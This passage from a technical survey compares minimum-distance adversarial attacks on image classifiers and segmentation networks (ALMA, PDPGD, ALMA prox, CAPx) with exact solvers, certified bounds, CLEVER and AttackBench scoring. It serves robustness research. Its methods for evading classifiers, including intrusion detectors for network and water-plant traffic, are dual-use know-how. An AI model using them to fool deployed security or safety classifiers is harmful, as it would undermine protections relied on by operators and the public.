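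ALMA sets μ to a weighted average of its old value and the new slope. Setting μ directly to the new slope made it spike, so the penalty outweighed the distance and the perturbation grew. With a weight of 0.9 on the old value, μ would go from 1 to 1.017 in the example above, instead of 1.17. On one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 norm was 1.71 with this smoothing and 2.13 without it. Shorter runs need less smoothing, so the weight on the old value is 0.5 for 100 iterations and 0.9 for 1,000.

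ALMA raises ρ only when the search seems stuck. Every ten iterations, it multiplies ρ by 1.2 if the attack has never found a misclassified image and y has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check. A larger ρ makes success more likely but tends to enlarge the final perturbation. Textbook methods multiply ρ by 2 to 100 but update it much less often.

ALMA also adapts the step size to the image, choosing it so that the first step covers a set distance, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1. It keeps the step size constant until the first success and then shrinks it to a hundredth of its initial value.

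### ALMA against attacks built for one norm

The ℓ2 comparison used the ten networks on which FMN and DDN had given mixed results. Each cell gives the geometric means of the success rate, the median distance and the number of forward and backward passes per image.

| ℓ2 attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 99.7%; 2.38; 200 | 100%; 0.40; 200 | 100%; 0.38; 200 |
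| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 100%; 1.61; 2,000 | 100%; 0.38; 2,000 | 100%; 0.35; 2,000 |
| FAB, 1,000 iterations | 96.3%; 1.77; 12,001 | 100%; 0.41; 12,001 | 98.9%; 0.35; 27,010 |
| Targeted APGD, binary search over budgets | 99.98%; 2.52; 24,524 | 100%; 0.38; 10,666 | 100%; 0.34; 12,164 |

With 1,000 iterations, ALMA tied with DDN on MNIST and found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN and FMN on the other datasets. APGD was marginally better on ImageNet but needed six times as many passes. ALMA's weakest ℓ2 result was on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. Its median perturbation there was 4.96 after 100 iterations and 1.26 after 1,000. DDN reached 0.97 after 1,000 iterations but failed on 0.7% of the images.

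ALMA did less well in ℓ1. The next table gives success rates and median distances for the longer runs.

| ℓ1 attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 100%; 7.16 | 100%; 3.69 | 100%; 12.10 |
| FMN | 95.4%; 7.34 | 99.8%; 3.54 | 93.9%; 7.58 |
| FAB | 99.8%; 24.21 | 99.0%; 3.78 | 89.1%; 8.88 |
| EAD | 97.8%; 19.19 | 100%; 5.44 | 100%; 12.83 |

Rony, Granger and colleagues point out that FMN and FAB achieved their smaller ImageNet medians with lower success rates, but that does not explain the whole gap. On the ImageNet network trained against ℓ2 attacks, FMN succeeded on every image with a median of 30.5, compared with 40.4 for ALMA. On the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, EAD also succeeded on every image, with a median of 6.3 compared with ALMA's 10.3.

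### Distances that follow human vision

ALMA's main advantage is that it works with any distance that has a useful gradient. The user supplies the distance function and the length of the first step. Rony, Granger and colleagues tried it with two distances meant to match human perception. CIEDE2000 is a formula for how different two colours look, and ALMA accumulates the differences over all the pixels. LPIPS runs the original and adversarial images through a separate neural network and compares the network's internal responses.

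For CIEDE2000, they compared ALMA with an existing attack, PerC-AL, and with a Carlini–Wagner attack they adapted to the new distance. ALMA's median distances were 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on ImageNet, while PerC-AL's were 2.72 and 3.42. But PerC-AL's code computed the colour formula and its gradients incorrectly, so the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack is the better comparison. Its medians were 0.93 and 1.39, and it used more than five times as many passes as ALMA.

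The LPIPS averages hide a split between defended and undefended networks. The table gives median distances, multiplied by 100.

| Network | ALMA, 1,000 iterations | Adapted Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1.82 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.24 | 2.39 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 2.90 | 2.22 |
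| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 2.11 | 1.68 |

ALMA's better average on ImageNet comes entirely from the undefended network. On all four adversarially trained networks, the slower search over fixed weights found smaller perturbations than ALMA did. ALMA used 2,000 passes there instead of roughly 13,000 to 16,000, but someone who relied on it alone would have overestimated the networks' robustness in LPIPS.

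### The primal-dual attacks as a game

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the search as a game between two players. The first chooses the perturbation to minimise its size plus the weighted penalty. The second chooses the weight, and raises it as long as the network still classifies the image correctly. Once the label changes, the weight can fall. In optimisation theory, the perturbation is the primal variable and the weight is the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual".

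The players use different measures of misclassification. The first needs a gradient, so its penalty is the logistic loss log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. The second only needs to know whether the attack has succeeded, so it uses the actual classification error. The logistic loss would be unsuitable for the second player because it never reaches zero. It is 0.69 on the boundary and still 0.31 at a margin of −1, so a player who treated it as the amount of violation would keep raising the weight after the attack had succeeded. With two measures, however, one player's loss no longer equals the other's gain, so the theory guarantees only a weaker form of equilibrium.

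The attack updates both variables in every iteration, with one forward and one backward pass. It changes the weight by multiplication, which keeps it positive, and smooths it with a moving average, as ALMA does. The basic version, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), uses the gradients of both the norm and the loss, which works for ℓ2.

### Proximal steps

For the other norms, Matyasko and Chau use primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD). It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone. A proximal step then reduces the norm without using its gradient. Given a proposed perturbation v, it chooses the vector u that minimises

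λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂².

The first term favours a small perturbation, and the second keeps u close to the proposal.

For ℓ1, each value is a separate problem. Take v = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and λ = 0.2. For the first value, the slope of 0.2u + ½(u − 0.5)² is zero at u = 0.3. For the third, the slope would be zero at u = −0.1, but the penalty equals 0.2u only for positive u, so the best choice is u = 0. The result is (0.3, −0.1, 0). This operation, called soft thresholding, is the shrinking step that EAD uses.

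The table shows the proximal step for each norm, applied to the same vector. λ is smaller for ℓ0 because a weight of 0.2 would remove all three changes.

| Norm | Proximal step | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | move every value towards zero by λ | 0.2 | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shorten the whole vector by λ | 0.2 | (0.33, −0.20, 0.07) |
| ℓ∞ | cap the largest values, removing λ in total | 0.2 | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) |
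| ℓ0 | undo every change smaller than √(2λ) | 0.02 | (0.5, −0.3, 0) |

When two changes are nearly tied for the largest, the ℓ∞ proximal step lowers both. This avoids the problem Carlini and Wagner had with this norm, where gradient descent reduced one large change while another grew. For colour images, the ℓ0 version treats the three values of a pixel as a group and restores the pixel only if all three changes are small.

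### How well the primal-dual attacks perform

Matyasko and Chau tested three networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, one undefended and two adversarially trained. Each run took 500 iterations, and another 500 at the end refined the best result, so 100 restarts took about 100,000 passes per image. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the three networks and five budgets. Each cell lists the figure for fewer restarts (10 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one on Restricted ImageNet), then for ten times as many, then for the best other attack.

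| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 56.0%; 55.2%; 55.9% | 31.2%; 30.8%; 31.6% | 28.1%; 27.5%; 27.4% |
| ℓ2 | 33.9%; 33.1%; 34.7% | 36.1%; 35.9%; 36.6% | 32.1%; 31.2%; 32.7% |
| ℓ1 | 34.2%; 32.2%; 37.8% | 19.6%; 18.4%; 20.8% | 38.2%; 35.2%; 36.1% |
| ℓ0 | 43.2%; 40.6%; 50.0% | 27.3%; 25.0%; 30.5% | 33.4%; 28.8%; 46.3% |

The gains are large in ℓ0, moderate in ℓ1 and mostly below two percentage points in the other norms. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than the primal-dual attack in ℓ∞ and took 9.1 hours instead of 10.8 to test 1,000 images at five budgets. EAD found smaller ℓ1 perturbations than the primal-dual attack did on one adversarially trained Restricted ImageNet network, averaging 40.4 compared with 47.9.

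Some of the advantage may come from the restarts, which DDN and Carlini–Wagner did not get. In one ℓ2 comparison, on Restricted ImageNet, DDN with 1,000 iterations and the primal-dual attack with a single start each took about 2,000 passes. Average robust accuracy was 32.9% under DDN and 32.1% under the primal-dual attack, so learning the weight worked only slightly better than DDN's changing radius.

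Scionis and colleagues, who include ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD in their attack ensembles, changed the ℓ0 version of PDPGD to get sparser perturbations. They replaced its all-or-nothing threshold with the proximal step for ℓ2/3, a smoother substitute for ℓ0.

### A separate multiplier for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. An attack that aims to change the whole output has one constraint per pixel, or about two million for a 2,048-by-1,024 image from the Cityscapes dataset. Carlini and Wagner's search for a single weight cannot balance so many constraints. DeepFool and FAB are also unsuitable, because they project onto one estimated boundary.

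Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, extended ALMA by giving each pixel its own multiplier. They count an attack as successful when it changes the class of at least 99% of the labelled pixels. If a few pixels are hard to misclassify, their multipliers could keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation, so the attack gradually ignores more of the hardest pixels, up to 1% by the last iteration. It also multiplies all the constraints by a common factor, which it lowers when enough pixels are misclassified and raises when too few are.

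The ALMA prox attack minimises the ℓ∞ norm with a proximal step that accounts for the pixel range. For any given cap on the changes, the best perturbation is the proposed one clipped to both the cap and the valid range. A search that discards a third of the interval each round then finds the cap in at most 29 rounds, without running the network.

Rony and colleagues also criticise PDPGD's proximal step because it does not use the same scaling as the gradient step, which gives every value its own step size. Even on convex problems, this mismatch can make the method converge to a point that is not the solution. ALMA prox uses the same scaling in both steps.

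The table gives median ℓ∞ distances in brightness levels, where one level is 1/255. DAG is an earlier segmentation attack that adds up gradients until enough pixels are misclassified. The researchers adapted FMN and PDPGD to the task. A targeted attack had to produce a particular, plausible street layout. "Failed" means the attack did not succeed on at least half of the images.

| Network and goal | DAG | FMN | PDPGD | ALMA prox |
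|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), undefended, untargeted | 5.69 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Cityscapes, undefended, untargeted | 6.30 | 1.97 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Cityscapes, undefended, targeted | 11.34 | failed | 14.51 | 1.15 |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained, untargeted | 16.99 | 37.54 | 43.61 | 0.81 |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained, targeted | 31.60 | failed | failed | 3.64 |

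The adversarially trained network looked highly robust under every attack except ALMA prox. But rounding to whole brightness levels would erase the smallest perturbations. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, like those they compared it with, does not produce valid 8-bit images.

### Data with rules of its own

Multipliers can also enforce requirements other than misclassification. In an altered loan application, for instance, the debt-to-income ratio must still equal the debt divided by the income. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters a classifier's decision and satisfies all these rules. They use one multiplier for the decision and one for each rule.

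The paper compares its attack, CAPx, with PGD, which ignores the rules, and MoEvA2, which evolves a population of candidates instead of following gradients. An attack succeeded only if it changed the decision, obeyed the rules and stayed within an ℓ2 distance of 0.4. The table gives success rates for searches of 300 and 625 iterations. MoEvA2 also had ten times as many candidates in the longer search.

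| Data | PGD, short | CAPx, short | MoEvA2, short | CAPx, long | MoEvA2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0% | 45.2% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Medical-device traffic | 12.6% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution network | 1.0% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

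MoEvA2's larger search clearly outperformed CAPx on the loan data, which suggests that CAPx missed many valid changes there. But each MoEvA2 iteration took 6 times as long as a CAPx iteration on that dataset and about 70 to 110 times as long on the others. The results for the two water systems are harder to interpret, because Nishad and colleagues had no list of physical rules and inferred linear relations from normal sensor readings. A change that satisfies those relations may still be physically impossible.

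*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) applies the idea to attacks that do not minimise distance. It adds a dual variable for a limit on the perturbation's ℓ1 size and uses it to correct each step of an existing attack, usually leaving the rest of the attack unchanged.

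## Small networks where the exact distance can be computed

On a small network, a solver can find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no closer one exists. The distance to that example is the exact minimum, so researchers can measure how much attacks overestimate it. In most such tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were on average less than 25% larger than the minimum, and the smallest perturbation found by any of seven attacks was 2% to 5% larger. On larger networks, researchers can usually only place the true distance between a proven lower bound and an attack's upper bound.

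### Why the exact problem is hard

The exact solvers described here work on networks built from the ReLU function, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks can evaluate any logical formula because they can compute "and", "or" and "not". If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b", and 1 − a computes "not a".

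Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that attacking ReLU networks is NP-complete. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each, and turn the list into a network whose decision changes only at inputs that encode a satisfying choice. An attack that found an adversarial example within the budget whenever one existed would therefore solve 3SAT, which has no known efficient algorithm. Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only one forward pass, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to check that none exists.

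The proof concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose its networks without considering whether training would produce them, so the exact distance may be much easier to compute for a particular trained network.

### Solving one ReLU at a time

A classifier with one input value and one ReLU shows how an exact solver works. Its input t lies between 0 and 1, and its margin is

m(t) = 0.8 − t − 5·ReLU(0.48 − t).

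At t = 0.5 the ReLU's output is zero, the margin is 0.3, and the margin's gradient is negative. An attack that follows the gradient therefore increases t and reaches the boundary at 0.8, a distance of 0.3. But the ReLU switches on below 0.48, and the margin falls to zero at 0.4, a distance of 0.1.

A solver finds the nearer point by treating the two states of the ReLU separately. With the ReLU off, the margin is 0.8 − t and the boundary is at 0.8. With it on, the margin is 4t − 1.6 and the boundary is at 0.4. The network is linear in each case, so for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, finding the nearest adversarial example within each case is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 72 ReLUs has up to 2⁷² cases, or about 5 × 10²¹.

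Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write all the cases as one problem. Let z be a ReLU's input, y its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z, with l negative and u positive. A variable a records whether the ReLU is on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

In the example, z is 0.48 − t, so l is −0.52 and u is 0.48. If a is 0, the third condition forces y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs where z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z, and the first allows only inputs where z ≥ 0.

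The solver minimises the distance under these conditions. It first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear program whose minimum cannot exceed the true distance. It then fixes one a at a time to 0 or 1, and discards a branch once its lower bound exceeds the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far.

Many ReLUs need no such choice. If no perturbation of the permitted size can change the sign of a ReLU's input, the solver can treat that ReLU as fixed on or off. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, only about 121 ReLUs per image remained undecided, and the solver took 3.5 seconds on average. On an adversarially trained network of the same design, about 546 remained undecided and the average time was 136 seconds.

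*Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver, a program that combines logical search with arithmetic, and tests it on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. The algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough.

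### The gap left by the Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97% accuracy. They also trained a second version of it adversarially. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images. Reluplex only determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they started from the distance the attack found and used binary search to locate the minimum to within 0.001.

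The table covers the cases that Reluplex solved before timing out, though the paper doesn't state the time limit. The last column is the average of the per-case reductions.

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner distance | True minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
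| Undefended, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to say much about the undefended network in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the solved cases for that network were probably the easier ones, since the attack's average distance was 0.042 for them and 0.063 for all 90.

The averages also hide large errors. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% lower, depending on the target. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction, as in the one-ReLU example. The attack found the true nearest example when given a small first step towards it, but random first steps did not help much.

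The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both, adversarial training raised the average true ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average Carlini–Wagner distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Reluplex's exact distances prove that adversarial training made this network more robust on average, although it brought the nearest adversarial example closer in 7 of the 35 cases.

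### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues' solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, so they could run it on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs. The table compares robust accuracy under PGD with the true robust accuracy, or with a range if some images timed out. Every network except the adversarially trained one was trained with a method designed to make robustness provable.

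| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST, fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 88.5% | 69.2–85.6% |
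| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

The errors look small at a budget of 0.1 partly because few images were vulnerable. Among images that the convolutional network classified correctly but that had an adversarial example within the budget, PGD failed to find one for 11% at 0.1 and 43% at 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD usually succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original input, and failed much more often when its distance was just under the budget. Then only a small part of the permitted region leads to an adversarial example, so a random starting point is likely to miss it. They warn that training could favor networks whose nearest adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the budget, because these networks would look robust to PGD without being so.

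### How well a pool of attacks predicts the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi ran the largest of these comparisons, using seven attacks and Tjeng and colleagues' solver. They computed ℓ∞ distances for 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, using nine networks per dataset. The networks had 1,922 to 79,510 parameters and covered three designs and three training methods. The solver had up to 120 seconds for exploratory runs and 7,200 seconds for a main run. The project used about 45,000 core-hours.

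The table shows how far each attack's average distance exceeded the exact one, with the attacks' stronger settings.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
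| Closest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

(The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, found an adversarial example for only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. For attacks that need a budget, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest one that worked.)

The pool did much better than any single attack because different attacks did well on different images. On MNIST, removing Brendel–Bethge increased the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, even though four other attacks had a similar or smaller error on their own. Removing the fast gradient sign method and random noise made no difference. Brendel–Bethge's error on CIFAR-10 also depended on its settings, falling from 509% to 51% with fewer iterations and a step size 100 times as large.

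The pool's distances also followed the exact ones closely. A straight line fitted to each network's distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so a simple formula might correct the attacks' distances. But fitting the line requires exact distances for the same network, and the correction can fail in the extremes. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, a correction designed to cover 99% of images covered about 90% of new ones.

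Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which the solver could not finish, 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network the share was 44%. If attacks also do worse on those images, the true errors are larger than the table shows.

### From small networks to large ones

Five of the six network designs in that study have a single layer of ReLUs, and the sixth has two. DeepFool's linear steps suit such shallow networks, and its ℓ∞ distances on CIFAR-10 were only 6% too large. On a Wide ResNet, however, DeepFool's median ℓ2 distance was about three times SuperDeepFool's. The norms differ, but so large an error suggests that an attack's accuracy on a shallow network is a poor guide to its accuracy on a deep one.

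The networks were also inaccurate by current standards. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks classified 48% to 56% of ordinary test images correctly. None of the networks was designed to obscure its gradients. Even on MNIST, some attacks, such as Brendel–Bethge in ℓ0, greatly overestimated distances for networks trained for provable robustness.

On small networks, gradient attacks can come close to the true minimum when the gradients are informative, and combining attacks removes much of the remaining error. The attacks' failures are easier to generalise to larger networks than their successes. If gradient descent gets stuck 40% above the minimum on a network with 72 ReLUs, there is no reason to assume that it finds the minimum on a network with millions. For networks that large, benchmarks usually compare each attack with the smallest distance found by any attack in a pool, which is only an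 upper bound on the true minimum.

### Certified lower bounds

A verifier can prove a lower bound without examining every combination of ReLUs, which gives

certified lower bound ≤ true distance ≤ attack's distance.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. In the one-ReLU example, suppose t can move by ε from 0.5. Then t is at most 0.5 + ε, and for ε above 0.02 the ReLU's output is at most ε − 0.02. The margin is therefore at least

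0.8 − (0.5 + ε) − 5(ε − 0.02) = 0.4 − 6ε,

which stays positive until ε reaches 0.067. The certified bound is 0.067, the true distance 0.1 and the gradient attack's distance 0.3. The bound is too low because the calculation assumes that t takes its highest value in one term and its lowest in another.

Linear bound propagation avoids this error by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, which keeps track of how its output depends on t. Here it would certify the exact distance, 0.1, but in larger networks the errors of many ReLUs add up. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced methods of this kind that were at least 100 times as fast as linear programming and gave bounds of similar quality. Tjeng and colleagues compared several such bounds with exact targeted distances for 100 MNIST images, using networks with 20 ReLUs per hidden layer. The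 best ℓ∞ lower bound was less than half the true distance, and the gap grew with depth.

The gap between the share of inputs that attacks change and the share that recent verifiers leave possibly vulnerable still varies widely. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports a narrow gap at a budget of 0.1, where PGD changed the decision on 12% of inputs for one network and 10% for another, and the verifier left at most 12% possibly vulnerable for either. The true shares are therefore within two percentage points of PGD's.

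The gap can be very large in ℓ2, because standard bound propagation encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the corners of that box are about 55 (√3072) times as far from the image as the ball's surface. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived linear bounds for the ball itself and tested them on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. The table gives verified accuracy, the share of images that a method proves robust, at the same ℓ2 budget.

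| Verifier | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (adds a search over ReLU states) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (adds further constraints) | 6.0% |
| Product of each layer's maximum stretch | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

Every row used the same network, so α-CROWN's figure was at least 61 percentage points below the true robust accuracy. Most of the gap between α-CROWN and an attack came from the verifier, but no one could have known this from the gap alone.

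SDP-CROWN works best on networks trained to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without that restriction. SDP-CROWN encloses the set of values entering each layer in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be far too wide if the true set is narrow and tilted. Tracking the tilt raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods, and adding a search over ReLU states raised the gain to between 27 and 63.5 points.

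Attacks can also give loose bounds. *E-Globe* (2026) compares bounds on the lowest margin within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. For the first 100 CIFAR-10 images, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD's bounds were often more than 0.2 above the optimum, while those from the paper's method were within 0.005. A loose bound makes an image wrongly count as robust only if the true minimum is negative and PGD's bound is positive, so the effect on robust accuracy may be smaller.

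In ℓ0, the two bounds are sometimes equal. *FocusBranch* (2026) shows images for which its verifier proves that no change to ε pixels alters the decision, while a change to ε + 1 pixels does, so the minimal distance is exactly ε + 1. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks progress on verifiers by running them on standard hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

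### CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a robustness score that needs no attack and can handle ImageNet networks. It starts from a true lower bound. If the gap between the logits of the predicted class c and another class k can shrink by at most Lₖ per unit of distance, then

distance ≥ the smallest value of (f_c(x) − fₖ(x)) / Lₖ over all other classes k.

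Lₖ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient within a chosen radius of the image. The bound is valid only up to that radius. In the one-ReLU example, the steepest slope is 4, so the bound is 0.3/4 = 0.075, which is below the true distance of 0.1.

Finding the steepest slope of a large network exactly is impractical, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes gradients at random points near the image, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to those maxima to estimate the overall maximum. If the samples miss a small steep region, the estimated slope is too low, which makes the score too high, possibly higher than the true distance.

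Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If a network first rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels, its decisions hardly change, but its gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would score a fragile network as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theory and still leaves the gradient at zero for nearly all random samples. Goodfellow added that numerical rounding can cause the same failure without warning the user.

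In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the rounding problem in softmax, and samples many points, which helps it escape small regions with useless gradients. For a known rounding step, they proposed computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images. With the second-ranked class as the target, the average ℓ2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance was 0.206.

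This answers the staircase example for users who know about the rounding step and can work around it. It does not help if nobody has noticed the masking, and a score below the distance an attack finds can still be above the true minimum distance.

Later comparisons with validated methods found that CLEVER both underestimated and overestimated Lipschitz constants. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CLEVER's estimates were almost always too low, by about 1% on average, which would make the resulting distances slightly too high. For one network, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at every other point, and the validated method showed that the 127 was wrong.

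## How AttackBench and attack ensembles compare attacks at equal cost

Researchers can judge an attack only against other attacks when the network is too large for exact solvers. Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats its predecessors, but their results often conflict. DDN, for example, beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet in one study and lost to it in another. AttackBench runs many attacks on the same networks and images with the same limit on computation. Later work uses its scoring method to choose which attacks to combine.

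### Why papers disagree about the best attack

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces the conflicts to differences in how researchers test attacks. Studies use different networks and measures, such as the success rate at one budget or the median distance. They also use different code, because library developers often rewrite an attack without checking the new version against the original.

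Attacks also differ in how much computation each iteration takes. With ten classes and a limit of 1,000 iterations, FMN would make 2,000 passes and AdvLib's version of FAB about 11,000.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench places a wrapper around the network that counts forward and backward passes for each image. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class for any input and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without crashing but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the closest misclassified image from the whole run, since some programs return only the last image they tried.

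Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to produce a minimum distance. In ℓ∞, the search starts at a budget of 1/255, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has both a failure and a success, it bisects the interval between them. If the attack needs a budget of at least 5.3/255, for example, the search fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Cinà and colleagues allow ten runs in total, so the remaining six can narrow the answer to an interval about 0.06/255 wide. But the ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets only about 100 steps.

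Every attack uses its default settings, except that most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack run a shorter search to fit the limit. Attacks that stop before reaching the limit use much less computation. Passes also take different amounts of time in different programs.

### The attack optimality index

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found. These distances give the robustness curve of an imaginary best attack. The score compares the area under an attack's own curve with the area under this best curve:

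index = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A_best).

Here ρ₀ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A and A_best are the areas under the two curves from 0 to ε₀. Cinà and colleagues call the score on one network "local optimality" and its average over several networks "global optimality". Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index.

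Take three images that the network classifies correctly, with best distances of 1, 2 and 3. Then ρ₀ is 1, ε₀ is 3, and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 2. An attack that finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 3 has an area of 2.17. Its index is

(3 − 2.17) / (3 − 2) = 0.83.

The hardest image strongly affects this number. If its best distance were 30 instead of 3 and the attack matched it, the same error on the second image would give an index of 0.99. A gap of less than one percentage point can therefore correspond to a noticeable difference on typical images. However, the index ignores any error on the hardest image because the curves stop at ε₀, so distances of 1, 2.5 and 30 would score 0.83 in the original example.

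The index's main limitation is that it depends on which attacks are in the pool. An attack that finds distances of 1, 2 and 3 for three images scores 100% if no other attack in the pool does better, even if the true minimal distances are half as large. If a new attack then finds a distance of 1.5 for the second image, the old attack's score drops to 86% although its results have not changed.

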